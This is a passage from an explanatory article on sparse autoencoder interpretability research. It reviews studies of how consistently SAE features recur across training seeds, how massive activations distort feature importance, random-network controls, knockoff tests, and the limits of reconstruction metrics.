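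Sometimes one choice of axes fits better than others, for example if the streets form a grid. A network can similarly have special directions. If a later neuron applies a threshold to the activation along one direction, that direction affects the network's computation whether or not an SAE finds it. So when a feature doesn't recur, the network may have no special direction in that region, or it may have one that some of the SAEs missed.

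A feature that recurs in every training run may still not be a variable the network uses. An SAE could learn "red triangle" from every seed, even if later layers use colour and shape separately. Recurrence shows only that a feature comes from the data and training objective rather than the seed.

### Unstable features in a stable region

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the runs. About 52 per cent of features were "stable", recurring in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were "unstable", recurring in at most 5 per cent. The unstable share fell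 with more training but levelled off at around 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens, so a shortage of data does not fully explain the instability.

Stable and unstable features respond to different things. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of the unstable features and 11 per cent of the stable ones. The stable features more often fired on phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics. To compare their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of each kind, using four times as many unstable features because those fire less often. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, which made little difference.

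As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, even though individual features did not recur. The directions that best summarised the unstable features in one dictionary also summarised those in other dictionaries well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run produces different axes within a shared subspace.

By their measure, the subspace spanned by the unstable features covers about 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable features. A random subspace covering 60 per cent of the dimensions would capture about 60 per cent of any direction's squared length on average, so we should expect some overlap between runs by chance. The shared subspace could also be where GPT-2's activations vary most.

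To show that their explanation could work, they made artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty were in general position, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the features for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. We would expect this from the condition for a unique code, because any three directions in a plane can be combined to give zero.

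If a change of seed preserves the subspace and the relations within it but not the individual axes, that might seem to favour the structured-code view, because content could then belong to the whole arrangement rather than to single features. This fits cases like the weekday circle, where position on the circle matters and the features that cover it depend on the SAE.

But the 20 directions in the artificial data were separate items that could each be present or absent, as the detector view supposes. The SAEs failed to find them because they were packed into a plane. We would therefore see unstable axes whether a network contained many detectors that were hard to separate or no detectors there at all. Moreover, the features in GPT-2 that matter most to reconstruction and prediction are mostly ones that recur individually. The result favours the structured-code view only where there is separate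 evidence that later layers use relations within the subspace.

### Crowded features and important ones

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that crowded features were more likely to recur across seeds than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, which would follow if unstable features came from crowded regions. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds and measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding alone predicted which features were stable with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency.

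Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features fired on the same tokens, since a feature in a crowded region could match one in another dictionary just by having many directions nearby. The median correlation between matched features' activations was 0.90, whereas the next-closest feature in the other dictionary showed almost no correlation. The matches therefore seem to be the same feature rather than arbitrary neighbours from a shared subspace. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to cover. They did not test whether the matched features play the same causal role, and they trained every run on the data in the same order, which probably made matching easier.

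Stability also depended heavily on how many features could be active. With 64 active features, 64 per cent of the dictionary was stable, but with 256 only 3.4 per cent was. Many features never fired in the second case, but even among those that did, only about 16 per cent were stable.

A feature's importance is hard to measure. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much switching each one off worsened the model's predictions. In five models, including GPT-2, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with the 19 to 27 expected for a random 50.

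The cause is a property of the activations called massive activations, a few extremely large values that depend little on the text. Because of them, a single direction can account for up to 99.9 per cent of the variance in a layer. An SAE can rebuild this direction in many ways. Suppose the vector is $(12, 0, 0)$. One SAE might use two features with directions $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$, each at strength 10:

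$$(6, 8, 0) + (6, -8, 0) = (12, 0, 0)$$

Another might use $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$, also at strength 10. Both reconstructions are exact, but each feature in the first pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with each feature in the second.

Switching off one feature in the first pair leaves $(6, 8, 0)$, which keeps half of the original vector but adds a large sideways component that the missing feature had cancelled. Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top feature's contribution in four models and reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage. These features look important largely because removing them breaks a cancellation inside the SAE's reconstruction.

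In the example, a single feature pointing along $(1, 0, 0)$ would need a strength of only 12, while each pair needs a total of 20. TopK training does not favour the lower total, but a penalty on activation strength does. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1 per cent. The network was the same in both cases, so a large change in stability can come entirely from the SAE.

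This is consistent with the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that stable features carry most of the signal, because the misleading features make up only about 1 per cent of the dictionary and random samples contain few of them. But researchers tracing circuits often pick the features with the largest effects, and those include many of the misleading ones. The problem did not appear in two Gemma 2 models, where 87 and 92 per cent of the top features recurred.

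Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features then recurred, but the figure for the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68 per cent. Massive activations explain why the features that seem most important are unstable, but not why so many others are.

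### A shovel and a yellow shovel

Even within one dictionary, a small change to the text can greatly change which features are active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that a yellow shovel is still a shovel. If features were separate detectors for its properties, adding "yellow" should activate some new features and leave the shovel features active.

One test put 200 nouns in sentences of the form "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives, and looked only at the features active on the noun. The adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 per cent of the previously active features. Of the features lost in the middle layers of one small Gemma model, about 60 per cent could still be found at earlier layers, so some of the information may have been used already or moved elsewhere.

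Feature absorption could explain some of the losses, if a feature for yellow tools took over from one for tools, although Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed a similar pattern. Bolik and colleagues also think that interference between directions is too weak to explain the losses.

The result counts against treating the active features as a simple list of the noun's properties. It is weaker evidence against detectors in general, because adding an adjective changes more than the description. For example, "shovel" no longer comes directly after "a", so a detector for a noun directly after an article should switch off. Researchers could check how many features also switch off when they add a word that hardly changes the meaning. The comparison would show how many of the original losses were due to the change in how the shovel is described.

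### Features from a network that has learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reported that explanation scores can be about as high for random networks as for trained ones. The researchers made the random networks by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same average size and spread. The scores were closest in the larger models.

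This does not mean that an SAE will find clear features in anything. In a further control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the explanations then did little better than chance. The random networks kept one vector per token, which is enough to preserve some structure from the text. If an activation vector is a sparse sum $\sum_i x_i\mathbf{W}_i$, multiplying it by a random matrix $M$ gives

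$$M\sum_i x_i\mathbf{W}_i = \sum_i x_i\,(M\mathbf{W}_i)$$

A random layer that merely passes sparse features on changes their directions but not their strengths, so an SAE can still find them in the layer's output.

Features in the later layers of trained models did respond to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The control therefore undermines the scores, but it does not show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, a claim the paper explicitly disavows.

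Stability across seeds distinguishes a trained GPT-2 from a randomly initialised one much better than convincing explanations do. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, and very few features recurred across seeds, although many still had convincing explanations. The architecture and SAE settings were the same as for the trained model, so they cannot explain its stable features on their own. This is good evidence that stable features reflect something GPT-2 learned, but not that later layers use each of them as a variable.

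### Dictionaries that are partly random

The partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* come in three versions, all trained on activations from a trained network. One has a frozen decoder, which keeps its random starting directions, and another has a frozen encoder. A "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder direction move, as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at or above 0.8. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

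| SAE | Variance explained | Best single feature for a concept (accuracy) | Causal editing (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The causal editing test measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The soft-frozen SAE did as well on this test as the fully trained one, and its features were almost as easy to explain, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

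However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a decoder direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a useful one can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So the decoder can still learn a great deal, and the encoder has no such limit. According to the paper's calculations, a random starting direction has almost no chance of lying within the limit of a given true feature, but a direction can be useful without getting that close.

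The fully frozen parts are a stricter test, and the trained SAEs have a clearer lead there. Across all the models and layers tested, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at finding concepts in 21 and at causal editing in 20. The control shows that a decent score on these tests does not establish that a dictionary has found the right directions. The paper describes the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method.

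Its experiment on artificial data is more worrying for SAEs. The researchers placed 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. Non-unique codes probably don't explain the low recovery. Any 40 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certainly independent, so each data point has only one code with 20 active directions. When all the directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them and the other designs found almost none.

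### Fake copies of features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting false discoveries, to guard against features that match a property by chance. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no further information about the property of interest.

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from a Pythia-70M dictionary and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. A classifier then had to predict the labels from the features and their knockoffs together. If it gives feature $j$ the weight $\beta_j$ and its knockoff the weight $\tilde\beta_j$, the feature's score is

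$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A feature unrelated to sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to luck. Enkhbayar set the threshold so that, on average, no more than 10 per cent of the selected features would be false discoveries, and 129 features passed. The method's formula implies that at most 11 features lost to their knockoffs by at least the threshold.

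The paper concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious. The second conclusion does not follow, because the method limits false discoveries among the features it selects but can miss real ones, especially if several features carry the same information. A rejected feature may be an excellent detector of something unrelated to sentiment, such as the names of actors. The limit on false discoveries also depends on a good model of how features vary together. Enkhbayar used a bell-shaped distribution, which is a rough fit for features that are usually at zero.

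A feature that passes is associated with the labels people gave the reviews, but this doesn't show that Pythia uses the feature. The method would be most useful for narrowing a list of candidate features before testing them by intervention.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary could contain only genuine network variables and still leave out much of what the network needs. Researchers test for this by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. They often report "loss recovered", which compares the result with what happens when the activations are all set to zero:

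$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

This scale can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because setting a whole layer to zero increases the loss so much. Suppose the model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 11.0 when the layer is set to zero, and is 3.2 with the reconstruction. The SAE recovers 97.5 per cent of the loss, but the probability the model assigns to the correct token still falls by about 18 per cent on average.

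The variance explained can mislead for a different reason. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the one dominant direction. This barely affected the score because only about 0.1 per cent of the total variance lay outside that direction. In the original Gemma Scope dictionaries, which many researchers use, the variance explained is nearly the same with or without the dominant direction.

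Better training recovers some of what is missing. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, replacing the activations damaged the model's predictions up to 44 per cent less. The SAEs still left a substantial part of the remaining variance unexplained, but they did better than standard methods that use the same number of directions without learning a larger dictionary.

Delisle and Tan cite work by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), which found that a linear function of the original activation vector can predict much of the reconstruction error. The error is therefore not just noise. It could come from directions the dictionary has not learned, or from an SAE that finds the right features but makes them too weak, as in the triangle example, where the error was exactly half of the original vector. According to Bolik and colleagues, the same work gives evidence that activations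 may also contain a nonlinear part, which a larger dictionary of directions would not be well suited to capture.

This affects how much we can conclude from steering. Templeton and colleagues left the reconstruction error in place when they clamped features, and the model may have needed that unexplained part to produce a sensible answer.
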